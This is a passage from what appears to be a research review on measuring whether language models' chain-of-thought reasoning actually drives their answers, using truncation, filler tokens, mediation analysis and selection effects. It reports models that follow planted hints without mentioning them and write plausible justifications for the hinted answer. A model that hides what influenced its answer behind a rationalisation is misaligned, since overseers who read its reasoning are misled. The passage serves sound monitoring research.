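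Jia and colleagues encountered saturation in a model they had trained to repair code. One of their scores measures how much the answer's probabilities change when the model can't consult the prompt while answering. The score varied strongly with the model's certainty, sometimes rising and sometimes falling as certainty increased. A difference in the score could therefore reflect the model's certainty more than its reliance on the bypass route.

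Jia and colleagues also measured how much the answer probabilities change when the model can't use its chain of thought, which is close to cutting the entire chain. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. Yet losing the chain of thought affected Qwen3-8B's answers less than the distilled model's. Jia and colleagues conclude that this score points in the wrong direction, but that follows only if acknowledging a hint goes together with depending on the written reasoning. The two can occur separately, because a model that writes that it is following a professor's opinion can still read that opinion in the prompt after the chain of thought is gone.

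Probability-based scores seem to reveal little about what the text contributes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares two measures across 56 combinations of model and benchmark: how often the model's internal probability for its answer had passed a threshold by the middle of the chain, and whether the text reached the answer at the same time as the internal state did. The rank correlation between them was 0.048, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the internal probability passes the threshold early, the text may also reach the answer early or may lag behind, and the first measure cannot distinguish these cases. Noise in either measure could also have lowered the correlation.

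*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) tests several scores on a benchmark in which annotators had marked some chains as unfaithful. One of these scores removes each step in turn and averages the change in the answer's probability. None of them identified the marked chains as well as checking whether the model's answer was wrong, which scored 0.696 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' labels don't record what the models computed, so a low score on this benchmark doesn't show that a measure failed to detect dependence. But the results suggest that such measures shouldn't be used as evidence of faithfulness without first accounting for whether the answer was correct.

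### Filler tokens as a control

Unlike truncation, filler removes the words but keeps positions at which the model can compute, so it seems able to separate h from t. If a row of dots gave a model the same unstated support as the real sentences, L measured with the dots would equal h, and subtracting it from L for the complete chain would leave t.

Researchers still use filler in scores. *CASE* (2026) replaces the chain of thought with dots for 500 questions and reports the share of answers that change:

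FT = (1/M) × Σ 1[answer with filler ≠ original answer], summed over M questions.

A higher value counts as more faithful. This is again a count of changed answers, so the threshold problems apply to it as well.

Replacing reasoning with filler can show that deleting it had an effect for reasons unrelated to what it said. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on prompts with two mathematics questions. They rewarded the model for answering the second question correctly and penalized it if its reasoning about the first contained anything relevant to the second. After training, deleting the reasoning about the first question lowered accuracy on the second from 96.5% to 94.4%. Replacing that reasoning with one random token fully restored accuracy, so the model needed something in that place, but the content didn't matter. With a deletion test alone, the 2.1-point drop would have looked like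 dependence on the reasoning.

Taking the result with filler as a measurement of h is much riskier, first because the result depends on the filler. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds on four-digit multiplication with Qwen3-235B. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples, but raised it when there were ten. On the same task, Fibonacci numbers raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B by 1.5 points from 90.6%, while lists of animals, fruits or colours lowered it to nearly zero. With those lists, the model often abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. A researcher could therefore get almost any value for h by changing the filler.

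The model may also do different things at dots than at words. Brauer and colleagues compared the two using the logit lens, which shows the words an intermediate hidden state would favour if it were the final one. With dots, the intermediate values of a system of equations appeared in the same order from earlier to later layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over many positions. In written reasoning, by contrast, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots therefore seem to give the model more room for the calculation it does when answering immediately, while it may do something different when writing out its reasoning. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task, not a quantitative result.

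Unlike dots, written results also give the early layers something to build on, including in computation that the model never writes down. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that small transformers can learn to use filler to match chain-of-thought reasoning on certain tasks, but notes that filler can't be expected to extend the range of solvable problems as a chain of thought does. Measuring with filler may therefore underestimate the unstated support that accompanies real text. In story Y, where h ends at 1.5, dots might give an L of only 0. Subtraction would then attribute 3 to the words instead of 1.5.

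The error could also go the other way, because the model has to work out what to write next at the position of a real word, which may leave less capacity for other computation than a dot does. Some kinds of filler help even when their positions can't draw on the question, so part of the gain may not come from reasoning about the problem. Nobody has shown which of these effects is largest in ordinary reasoning, so the direction of the error is unknown. A lack of benefit from dots, like the one Lanham and colleagues reported, also wouldn't show that h stays constant at the positions of real words.

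### Combining truncation with added mistakes

Adding a mistake changes the text's content without removing the text, which resolves one ambiguity that truncation leaves. In the example with an AOC of zero, cutting the text never changed the answer because the unstated support alone was enough to produce C. If the text argued against C as strongly as it had argued for it, L would end at 1 − 2 = −1 and the model would switch. The switch would show that the text affects the model's answer, which the flat curve had left open.

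A mistake in the third sentence could also help separate story X from story Y if it removed the stated support from the last two sentences and changed nothing else. L would then end at −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 in story X and at 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 in story Y, so the researcher could tell which story was true with one extra measurement.

But a mistake usually does more than remove support. A sentence claiming that wool heats the ice also argues for another option, with a strength, m, that the researcher doesn't know. L then ends at 0.5 − m in story X and 2 − m in story Y. The new test adds this unknown along with its measurement, so a result of 0 fits both story X, with m = 0.5, and story Y, with m = 2.

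Altering the stated reasoning also changes the hidden computation, because the model computes new activations at the altered words. In the procedure that Lanham and colleagues used, the model also writes a new continuation after those words, so both h and t can change from that point on. Their truncation and added-mistakes rankings agree closely, which makes it more likely that both tests measure something real about overall dependence. But this agreement doesn't show how much of that dependence comes from each source, since either source could produce it.

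### What would make the split identifiable

Any method that divides the curve needs information that isn't in the curve. The simplest approach is to assume that h stays at its starting value. Then t(k) = L(k) − L(0), which attributes the entire rise to the words. Anyone who takes a steep curve as proof that the model relied on its stated reasons is making this assumption. It gives a value of 4 for both stories, which is correct for story X, but the correct value for story Y is 1.5.

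Weaker assumptions give only a range for the words' final support. If neither contribution ever falls as the text gets longer, that support is between 0 and 4 in this example. This rules out combinations such as stated support of 6 and unstated support of −3, but the words could still account for none of the rise or all of it. If separate evidence showed that h ends at 0 or higher, the upper limit would drop to 3.

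To identify a single mix, researchers would have to change one contribution while holding the other fixed. Ideally they would measure L in four conditions: with both kinds of support, only the words, only the unstated support, and neither. In the example where each source adds 1.5 to a starting value of −2, the four results are 1, −0.5, −0.5 and −2. Each source adds 1.5 whether or not the other is present. The split is therefore 1.5 each, and the measurements confirm additivity, so researchers don't have to assume it. If they had recorded only whether the model chose C, the results would be yes, no, no and no, which would not reveal the equal split.

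The four conditions might instead show that the stated reasoning adds more when the unstated support is present. That surplus comes from the combination, so no further measurement could determine how much of it belongs to each. Researchers could report it separately or agree on a rule for sharing it, such as dividing it equally. A separate difficulty is that existing methods may not be able to change one route in a real model without disturbing the other.

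Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, makes a similar argument about reasoning research in general. Asking a model to reason in writing changes the visible text, the internal states and the amount of sequential computation at once, so any of the three could explain a gain in accuracy. Wang therefore asks for experiments that isolate the factor they manipulate, keep computation equal where possible, and specify beforehand which result would count against which explanation. In the equation above, h would have two parts, the results that the model works out silently and the general benefit of having more positions.

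Wang also concludes that existing evidence favours internal states as the main vehicle of reasoning. This conclusion is less secure than the point about experimental design because, as Wang acknowledges, few of the studies behind it held the amount of computation equal. When a model relies on both stated and unstated reasoning, neither may be the main vehicle. In story Y, for example, the two contribute exactly equally.

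### What a curve can still establish

The prompt stays the same at every cut, so if the model's answer changes along the curve, the missing part of the chain made a difference. That part may have mattered because of its words, because of the computation at their positions, or because the model needed some text to be there. In both stories X and Y, the third sentence raises L by 1.5, more than any other sentence does, so a researcher with a more precise but more demanding method would know to start with that sentence.

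At the left-hand end of the curve, with no reasoning, the model in the example gives its final answer a probability of only 27%. If the model really did answer without any new reasoning, the answer can't have been settled before it began to write, whichever explanation is true.

A match rate can stay flat even when the text contributes a lot, as the example with an AOC of zero showed. A flat probability curve that stays well away from 0% and 100% is stronger evidence against a large contribution from the text, because the stated and unstated contributions must both have stayed roughly constant or cancelled out at every cut. But this applies only to the curve for a single chain. Most published curves average over many questions, and an average can be flat even when none of the individual curves are.

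## Does a middling score describe every answer or an average of different ones?

A single dependence score, like a curve, can hide differences between answers when it is averaged over many questions. If a researcher alters the reasoning behind 100 answers, once each, and 40 of the answers change, the score is 0.4. Perhaps those 40 answers depended entirely on the reasoning and the other 60 didn't depend on it at all, or perhaps every answer had a 40% chance of changing. We can call the answers divided in the first case and uniform in the second.

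The difference matters to anyone who reads the reasoning. In the divided set, the text made no difference to 60 of the answers, and a reader who could identify them would know to look elsewhere for an explanation. In the uniform set there is nothing to identify, because every answer is equally likely to change. (A 40% chance of changing still doesn't mean that the text supplied 40% of the support for an answer, because of the threshold effects within a single answer.)

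Let q be the chance that an answer changes when the researcher alters its reasoning. In the divided set, q is 1 for 40 answers and 0 for the other 60. In the uniform set, q is 0.4 for every answer. With one trial per question, the score estimates the average of q, which is 0.4 in both sets. A larger dataset makes that estimate more precise but doesn't show how q varies between questions.

### Repeating the test on the same question

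A second trial on each question separates the two sets.

| Result of two trials | Divided set | Uniform set |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changes both times | 40% | 16% |
| Answer changes once | 0% | 48% |
| Answer never changes | 60% | 36% |

More generally, the share of answers that change both times estimates the average of q². Subtracting the square of the score gives the variance of q, which is 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24 in the divided set and 0.16 − 0.16 = 0 in the uniform one. Two trials can't show the full distribution of q, such as whether there are two groups of questions or three, but ten trials come much closer. In the divided set, every answer would change either ten times or never, while in the uniform set about 90% of the answers would change between two and six times.

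Repeated trials on a question are only informative if something varies between them. If the researcher reuses the same chain with the same alteration and always takes the model's most likely answer, every trial gives the same result. A set of questions that all depend partly on the written reasoning will then look split between questions where it matters and questions where it doesn't. Trying different alterations of one chain shows how much that chain matters, while sampling new chains shows how much written reasoning matters for the question. The two results may differ if the model relies on its text in some attempts and not in others.

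Sampled answers also vary when the text is unchanged, so a comparison needs the same number of trials with the original text. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* shows how large this variation can be. It took problems that a model had answered wrongly, added a hint toward the correct answer, and kept the cases where the model then gave that answer without mentioning the hint. A single new attempt without the hint solved 59% of these problems, so many of the changes that seem to come from the hint could have been ordinary sampling variation.

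The remaining 41% failed. If every problem had the same 41% chance of failure, about 17% would fail twice in a row, but 25% to 29% did. So the model could probably solve some problems often unaided and others only rarely. The paper therefore treats dependence on the hint as a property of the sampled answer, not of the problem.

Altering the reasoning text can also change an answer just because the altered text looks strange. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation. It found that raw rates of changed decisions greatly overestimated how much the models depended on their reasoning, because disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change a decision. A comparison of partial reasoning with neutral filler showed that the content had a modest but statistically reliable effect.

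### More answers affected, or larger effects

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, split an average score into two parts. They gave four openly available models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. In one of their tests, a second model replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite, and the researchers measured how far the log-probability of the original answer fell. The average fall is very nearly

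(share of answers that fall by more than 0.01) × (average fall among those answers).

On questions that mainly test knowledge, the share of affected answers rose from 4% in English to 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text for models to learn from. The average fall among those answers did not grow significantly. Resck and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its reasoning when it can't recall the answer, which happens more often in Yoruba.

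On questions that mainly test reasoning, the average stayed about the same across languages because two trends cancelled out. In languages with less text, the altered word affected more answers but had a smaller effect on each of them.

The 0.01 cutoff makes the shares harder to compare. When a model is nearly certain of an answer, the answer can lose a lot of support with little change in its probability, and so still count as unaffected. Part of the difference between languages could therefore come from models being more certain in English. But the trend in the average score on knowledge questions barely weakened when Resck and colleagues controlled for confidence in the answer. A larger worry is that the models produced a usable chain and answer for 97% of questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba, and they might have behaved differently on the rest.

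The split by language also doesn't show whether every answer in a language relies partly on the stated reasoning, or some answers rely on it and others don't. An answer that stayed the same when one word was altered might have changed with a different alteration, so the 35% in Yoruba is ambiguous in the same way as the original score of 0.4.

Averages can also make abrupt changes look gradual. If the answer is settled at a different sentence in each of four chains, the average of their early-answering curves rises in four even steps, although each individual curve jumps only once. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after each sentence and found that the model's confidence was usually close to its starting or final level. In the typical chain, the largest rise from a single sentence was 4.6 times the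 second largest. Some of this abruptness comes from measuring confidence as a probability, which climbs steeply around 50% even when log-odds grow evenly.

They also excluded chains when the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or when reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This removes many cases where the written reasoning adds to an answer the model already favoured, so the finding may not apply to mixed reliance in general.

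### Keeping only the correct answers

Some researchers, as mentioned earlier, score only the questions that a model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out how this changes the result. Their main variables each take the value 0 or 1:

- R is 1 if the answer relies on the written reasoning.
- S is 1 if the model has a shortcut, meaning a way to reach the answer without that reasoning.
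- C is 1 if the answer is correct.
- A is 1 if the answer changes appropriately after an intervention.

They call the average of A "faithfulness", although it is really a dependence score. Across all answers, the score is E[A]. Among correct answers, it is E[AC] / P(C=1). Subtracting one from the other gives the selection gap:

gap = (E[AC] − E[A] × P(C=1)) / P(C=1) = Cov(A, C) / P(C=1)

This is an identity, so it holds whatever the model does. The gap is zero if A and C are uncorrelated, or if every answer is correct, so the filter removes nothing.

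Two variables help explain why an answer's changing under intervention (A) might be correlated with its being correct (C). They are whether the answer relies on the stated reasoning (R) and whether the model has a shortcut to it (S). In Pan and Pan's simplest case, R and S are independent. An answer changes under intervention exactly when it relies on the stated reasoning, and it is correct if it relies on that reasoning, the model has a shortcut, or both. Suppose one third of answers rely on the stated reasoning and a quarter have a shortcut. Out of every twelve answers, on average, three rely on the reasoning alone, two have only a shortcut, one has both, and six have neither.

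| | Shortcut | No shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on the text | 1, correct | 3, correct |
| Doesn't rely on the text | 2, correct | 6, wrong |

Four of the twelve answers rely on the text, so the score for the whole population is 0.33. Six answers are correct, including those four, so the score for correct answers is 0.67. In the formula, the covariance is 1/3 − 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and dividing it by the accuracy of 1/2 gives the same gap of 1/3. This is the largest gap possible in the simple case when a quarter of answers have a shortcut.

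Keeping only the correct answers also creates an association between R and S. Across all twelve answers, a quarter of those that rely on the text have a shortcut, as do a quarter of those that don't. Among the correct answers, the share is still a quarter for those that rely on the text but 100% for those that don't, because an answer with neither would have been wrong. Statisticians call this collider bias. A researcher who looked only at correct answers might wrongly conclude that having a shortcut makes a model stop using its reasoning.

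The simple case assumes that R and S are independent. The hypothesis of Resck and colleagues suggests that this is often false, since a model that can recall the answer would rely less on its text. If all three answers with a shortcut were among those that don't rely on the text, seven would be correct and the filtered score would be 4/7, or 0.57, so the gap would be smaller but still large. Because R is either 0 or 1, the simple case also can't represent an answer that relies partly on the text.

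With other success rates, the filter can lower the score or reverse the ranking of two models. In one calculation by Pan and Pan, filtering raises one model's score from 0.45 to 0.50 and lowers another's from 0.70 to 0.31. For that calculation, Pan and Pan assumed that reasoning without a shortcut succeeds once in a thousand attempts. When they raised the rate to one in ten, reversals almost disappeared.

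### The measured gap

Pan and Pan then tested commercially available models on arithmetic problems in which each step uses earlier results. In their main run, they gave 1,000 problems to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

| | Changed appropriately | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 299 | 216 |
| Original answer wrong | 208 | 277 |

The score is 50.7% for all answers and 58.1% for correct ones, a gap of 7.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the intervals for the two smallest gaps included zero.

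The gap is real, but it may have little to do with reliance on written reasoning. Pan and Pan changed an intermediate value in the problem, not in the model's written reasoning, then posed the edited problem separately and checked whether the model gave the new correct answer. A model that can solve one version can probably solve the other, so A and C would be correlated even if the written steps had no influence. They also scored only one response per version of each problem, so the 50.7% could be an average of high and low rates on different problems or a similar rate on all of them.

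Difficulty partly explains the gap, because GLM-5.3 tended to do worse on both versions of problems with more steps. Differences in the number of editable steps account for 42.8% of the gap, with a wide interval of 27% to 69%. The source of the rest is unknown.

The detector found no shortcut use in the main runs, so the theory's claims about shortcuts remain untested. The problems included a suggested answer, usually correct, that the model could have copied. But the detector flagged a copied answer only if the model mentioned the suggestion or the answer was wrong, so it would have missed a model that silently copied a correct one. The simple case also fits the data badly. Given GLM-5.3's accuracy and overall score, it predicts a gap of 47.7 points.

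In a small separate test, Pan and Pan told models to rely on a stated value. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed a wrong value on all 12 problems that could reveal this. A filter that keeps only correct answers would remove all 12 cases. In an earlier test, GLM-5.3 used a shortcut five times, always with a correct value, so all five cases would pass the filter. A study that uses this filter may therefore include shortcuts only when they lead to correct answers.

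Other filters also change which cases are scored. Pan and Pan's review of 18 papers includes an unlearning test that uses only questions the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, and a hint test that keeps only answers that changed to match the hint.

### Accuracy as a confound

An older concern is that high accuracy limits how often reasoning can change a model's answers. If a model is 90% accurate both with and without reasoning, it must be right both times on at least 80% of questions, so reasoning can change at most 20% of its answers. In their 2023 comparison of model sizes, Lanham and colleagues treated frequent agreement between the two sets of answers as a sign of unfaithfulness, but accurate models would produce that agreement anyway.

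Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models. Some of the smallest models also often gave the same answer with and without chain-of-thought reasoning, even though they could barely do the tasks, because they favoured particular option letters. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the agreement rate by how often a model picked the same letter when they shuffled the options. Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the original score (R² = 0.025) and 74% in the corrected one. They concluded that researchers shouldn't use the rate of changed answers to measure faithfulness.

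Part of that 74% comes from the correction itself. Suppose a model can answer four-option questions correctly and gives the same answer 90% of the time. After the options are shuffled, its choice follows the content and lands on the same letter only about a quarter of the time, so its corrected score is 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. A model that always picks A gets 1 / 1 = 1. The correction therefore gives higher "unfaithfulness" scores to models that can answer the questions. Accuracy limits how often answers can change even without the correction.

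*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* later found a related problem at the level of single answers. In the benchmark it analysed, annotators marked 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with correct answers. A score that only detects wrong answers can therefore appear to detect unfaithfulness. Among wrong answers alone, none of the computed scores performed detectably better than chance. A language model asked to judge the chains did better, but its performance fell from 0.830 on correct answers to 0.679 on wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

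Among correct answers, the step-removal score averaged 0.405 for chains that annotators considered unfaithful and 0.230 for those they considered faithful, the reverse of what a faithfulness measure should show. This may be because a model that has really solved a problem can recover when a step is missing. The annotators may have known which answers were correct, which could have influenced their labels.

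Resck and colleagues tried to remove the influence of accuracy by keeping only correct answers. Their estimated effect of language on knowledge questions halved and was no longer statistically significant. But the filter also changed which questions were compared, removing more in languages where the models were less accurate. The smaller effect could mean that accuracy had inflated the original estimate, or that the filter had removed many of the answers that depended on the text.

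Scoring correct and wrong answers separately avoids having to choose between the two problems. GLM-5.3 scores 58.1% on correct answers and 42.9% on wrong ones. Since 51.5% of its answers are correct, the weighted average of the two is its overall score of 50.7%. Pan and Pan caution that the score for wrong answers is harder to interpret, because some of those answers may have changed by coincidence.

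## Can the two contributions be separated by intervening on each?

To measure how much the text route and the bypass route each contribute to a single answer, researchers have to change the prompt and the reasoning independently. They can do this with a planted hint, by giving the model either version of the prompt with either version of the reasoning. Scoring correct and wrong answers separately doesn't show how much each route contributed to any one answer.

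### Four combinations of prompt and reasoning

Researchers interpret such experiments with causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, which dates from 2001, Pearl (2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may also affect the disease being treated. To find the drug's natural direct effect, we would give patients the drug but have each take as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. To find its natural indirect effect, we would withhold the drug but have each patient take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

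Pearl notes that this would require testing the same patients with and without the drug, which is rarely feasible. The equivalent test is easy with a language model, because an experimenter can run the same model on both prompts and then combine either prompt with either chain of thought.

In the ice example, suppose the professor line now points to a wrong answer, B, the fan. Without the line, the model writes about wool. With it, the model writes that fans keep things cool, so moving air should protect the ice, and it never mentions the professor. (In a warm room, moving air actually melts ice faster.) Let x be the prompt without the professor line and x_h the prompt with it. Let c be the wool paragraph, c_h the fan paragraph, and p the probability that the model then answers B. These invented values cover the four combinations:

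| | Wool paragraph, c | Fan paragraph, c_h |
|---|---|---|
| No professor line, x | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Professor line, x_h | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The total effect of the hint is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. Zaman and Srivastava calculate the natural direct effect (NDE) by adding the hint and keeping the original reasoning, and the natural indirect effect (NIE) by keeping the original prompt and substituting the reasoning that the hint produced:

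NDE = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c) = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

NIE = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c) = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25

They then average each over all questions. In this example the two add up to only 0.45, which leaves 0.25 of the total effect. That remainder is the interaction:

p(x_h, c_h) − p(x_h, c) − p(x, c_h) + p(x, c) = 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.25

The fan paragraph raises the probability of B by 0.25 when the professor line is absent and by 0.50 when the line is present.

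### Where to count the interaction

*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) gives medical examples of this kind of effect. Radiation can damage the gonads permanently, so the damage can cause infertility even after the exposure ends, which is pure mediation. Acid reflux can damage the oesophagus in a way that heals if the reflux stops, so the damage leads to cancer only if the reflux continues. This is mediated interaction, because the damage and its cause must both be present. Half of the fan paragraph's effect is pure mediation and would remain if someone pasted the paragraph into a prompt without the professor line. The other half is mediated interaction and requires that line.

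If only the NIE counts as the text's contribution, the text's share of the total effect is 0.25 / 0.70, or 36%. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018), a paper about discrimination in automated decisions, instead defines the indirect effect as the part of the total effect that disappears when the cause stays in place but the intermediate variable returns to its original value. Here that part is p(x_h, c_h) − p(x_h, c) = 0.50, so the text's share is 71%. Because this version includes the interaction, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

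*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the smaller quantity the pure natural indirect effect and the larger one the total natural indirect effect. The 36% is the share of the hint's effect that the fan paragraph would produce by itself, and the 71% is the share that would disappear if the model had kept its original reasoning. Both are correct, so a percentage is ambiguous unless we know which definition it is based on.

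The interaction can even be the whole effect. In the earlier example where the model reached 70% only with both the professor line and the wool paragraph, the NDE and NIE are both zero, although the total effect is 40 percentage points. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body, and the drug and proteins can attack the disease only together.

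The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the professor line adds 1.35 and the fan paragraph adds 1.58. If the two effects were additive in log-odds, the probability of B with both would be 0.675, and the formula above would still give an interaction of 0.125. Half of the 0.25 interaction therefore comes from measuring in probabilities. In log-odds, the text's share is 44% without the interaction and 62% with it.

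### An earlier experiment with altered questions

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied mediation analysis to twelve language models, but they altered the question instead of adding a hint. In "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", for example, they replaced Vulcan with Neptune. They collected a chain of thought for each version of a question. The direct effect was the drop in accuracy when a model got the altered question with the original reasoning. The indirect effect was the drop when it got the original question with the reasoning for the altered one.

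On school mathematics, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 percentage points and a direct effect of 1.0, while GPT-4 had 21.0 and 30.0. GPT-4's indirect effect was lower because it often rejected the substituted steps and wrote correct ones, so the score partly reflects new reasoning. ChatGPT's indirect effect also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps, it was 15.3 points with ChatGPT's own chains and 2.6 with GPT-4's.

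Altering the whole question changes any shortcut along with everything the model legitimately needs from the question, so these figures can't show how a particular shortcut influenced the answer. Paul and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis doesn't evaluate the model's actual internal reasoning.

### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Zaman and Srivastava instead traced a single hint, using chains of thought that contained no hint-related words such as "Stanford" or "professor". They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B on StrategyQA and two sets of science questions, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, then tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. Besides the professor line, they used a metadata hint, which gives the answer in XML code, and a black-squares hint, which uses black squares to mark the correct options in four worked examples and the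 suggested option in the new question. The hints always pointed to an option the model hadn't originally chosen.

Under the professor hint, the NIE differed from zero for all three smaller models on all three tasks, so the stated reasoning carried some of the hint's influence without mentioning it. One example from the paper, about whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury, shows how this might happen. Without the hint, the model wrote that mercury's high viscosity would resist the coin's movement, and answered no. With a hint toward yes, it wrote that mercury has very low viscosity and that the flowing metal would carry the coin along.

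Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger depended on the hint, model and dataset. Under the professor hint, the direct effect was significantly larger for Gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. Across models, direct effects were generally larger for metadata hints and indirect effects for black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a metadata hint reveals the answer, which encourages the model to justify it afterwards, while the subtler black squares leave the model more to work out in its reasoning.

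Qwen-3-32B had a negative NIE under the metadata hint on both tasks. With the hint removed from the prompt, the reasoning the model had written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely than its original reasoning did. Yet the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer on 173 of 229 StrategyQA questions. It presumably influenced most of those answers through the bypass route or through an interaction with the text. Zaman and Srivastava don't report the interaction, although calculating it requires only one more number, the probability of the hinted answer in the model's ordinary run with the hint.

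Their results for Llama 3 8B may rest on little data, because the model often wrote nothing useful after seeing a hint. Of the 150 StrategyQA chains in which it followed the professor's hint without acknowledging it, only 16 were usable in another of their tests.

A more general concern is that the chains they print as examples end by naming the chosen option. If the chains in the mediation test did too, a model could get the hinted answer by copying the last line, as in Garcia's experiments with corrupted solutions. The NIE would still be an effect of the text, but it would be weak evidence that the reasons in the text had any influence. The original chain's last line would also lower the NDE, because the model would read a different answer just before choosing.

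Zaman and Srivastava also measured the combined probability of the options that the hint didn't suggest. They conclude that reasoning can work by suppressing those alternatives as well as by boosting the hinted answer. But if the options shared all of the probability, any loss for the alternatives would be an equal gain for the hinted answer. The two sets of results differ, so some probability must have moved to or from tokens that aren't option letters. Part of the apparent suppression may therefore be a change in how the model starts its answer.

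### Measures that need no planted hint

Jia and colleagues wanted measures that would work on any task without a specially designed hint. They based these measures on sufficiency, completeness and necessity, the three properties introduced earlier. To measure sufficiency, they gave the chain of thought to a separate reference model and calculated the entropy of its answer. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as the model spreads probability more evenly over the possible answers. Low entropy means that the text contains enough information to settle the answer, but it doesn't show that the original model used that information.

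For completeness and necessity, they restrict attention. One mask stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt, and another stops them from attending to the chain of thought. They then compare the answer's probabilities with and without each mask:

KL-DE = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

KL-Nec = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P))

P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought, and A is the answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and large when an answer that is likely under the first is very unlikely under the second. A high KL-DE should mean that the prompt affected the answer directly, and a high KL-Nec should mean that the model needed its reasoning.

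They also use gradients, which measure how much the model's output would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each input token. If g_t is the size of this response for token t, measured on the loss for the answer, then

Grad-DE = (sum of g_t over the prompt) / (sum over all tokens)

Grad-Nec = (sum of g_t over the chain of thought) / (sum over all tokens)

For example, if the sums are 3 for the prompt, 6 for the chain of thought and 1 for the answer, Grad-DE is 0.3 and Grad-Nec is 0.6.

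To test these measures, Jia and colleagues used the comparison described earlier, in which Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints more often than a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Entropy and both gradient scores ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, while KL-Nec ranked it as less faithful. KL-Nec's ranking isn't necessarily wrong, since acknowledgement and dependence are separate. The agreement of the other scores is also weak evidence in their favour, because with only two models, a score unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them as expected.

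As described earlier, saturation can make a real influence look small in KL-DE when the model is nearly certain of its answer. The divergence can also exaggerate an influence. Suppose masking the prompt makes a model switch between two options. If it goes from 90% confidence in one to 90% in the other, the divergence is 1.8. If it is 99.9% confident before and after the switch, the divergence is 6.9. These opposite distortions may explain why KL-DE sometimes rose and sometimes fell with certainty. Grad-DE varied more smoothly, so Jia and colleagues adopted the gradient scores as their main measures.

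A gradient measures the effect of an extremely small change to a token, which may be a poor guide to what would happen if someone replaced the word. The scores also add up responses over tokens, so a long chain of thought may get a larger share simply because it has more tokens. Jia and colleagues describe all their measures as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

For models whose weights are private, they suggest calculating the masked scores with an openly available reference model. This changes what the necessity score measures. If the reference model can solve the problem from the prompt alone, the score will be low even if the original model relied heavily on its own text.

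### Training models to use the text route

Jia and colleagues also tried to weaken the bypass route through training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and an update then makes the more successful attempts more likely. They left the attempts and rewards alone and changed only the update, in four alternative ways:

- The *update mask* prevents the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt during the update.
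- The *gradient mask* leaves that attention in place but stops the update from reinforcing it.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

In their first experiment, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. Ordinary training produced about 75% accuracy, which a model could get just by copying the guess. The model followed wrong guesses more often as training went on, but rarely included them in its reasoning. All four alternatives to ordinary training made the model include the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

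They then tested whether mentions of the guess in the reasoning affected the answer. They changed the guess's value in either the prompt or the chain of thought and compared how far each change shifted the answer. With ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changing the chain of thought had about as much effect as changing the prompt, or more, so the extra mentions did affect the answer.

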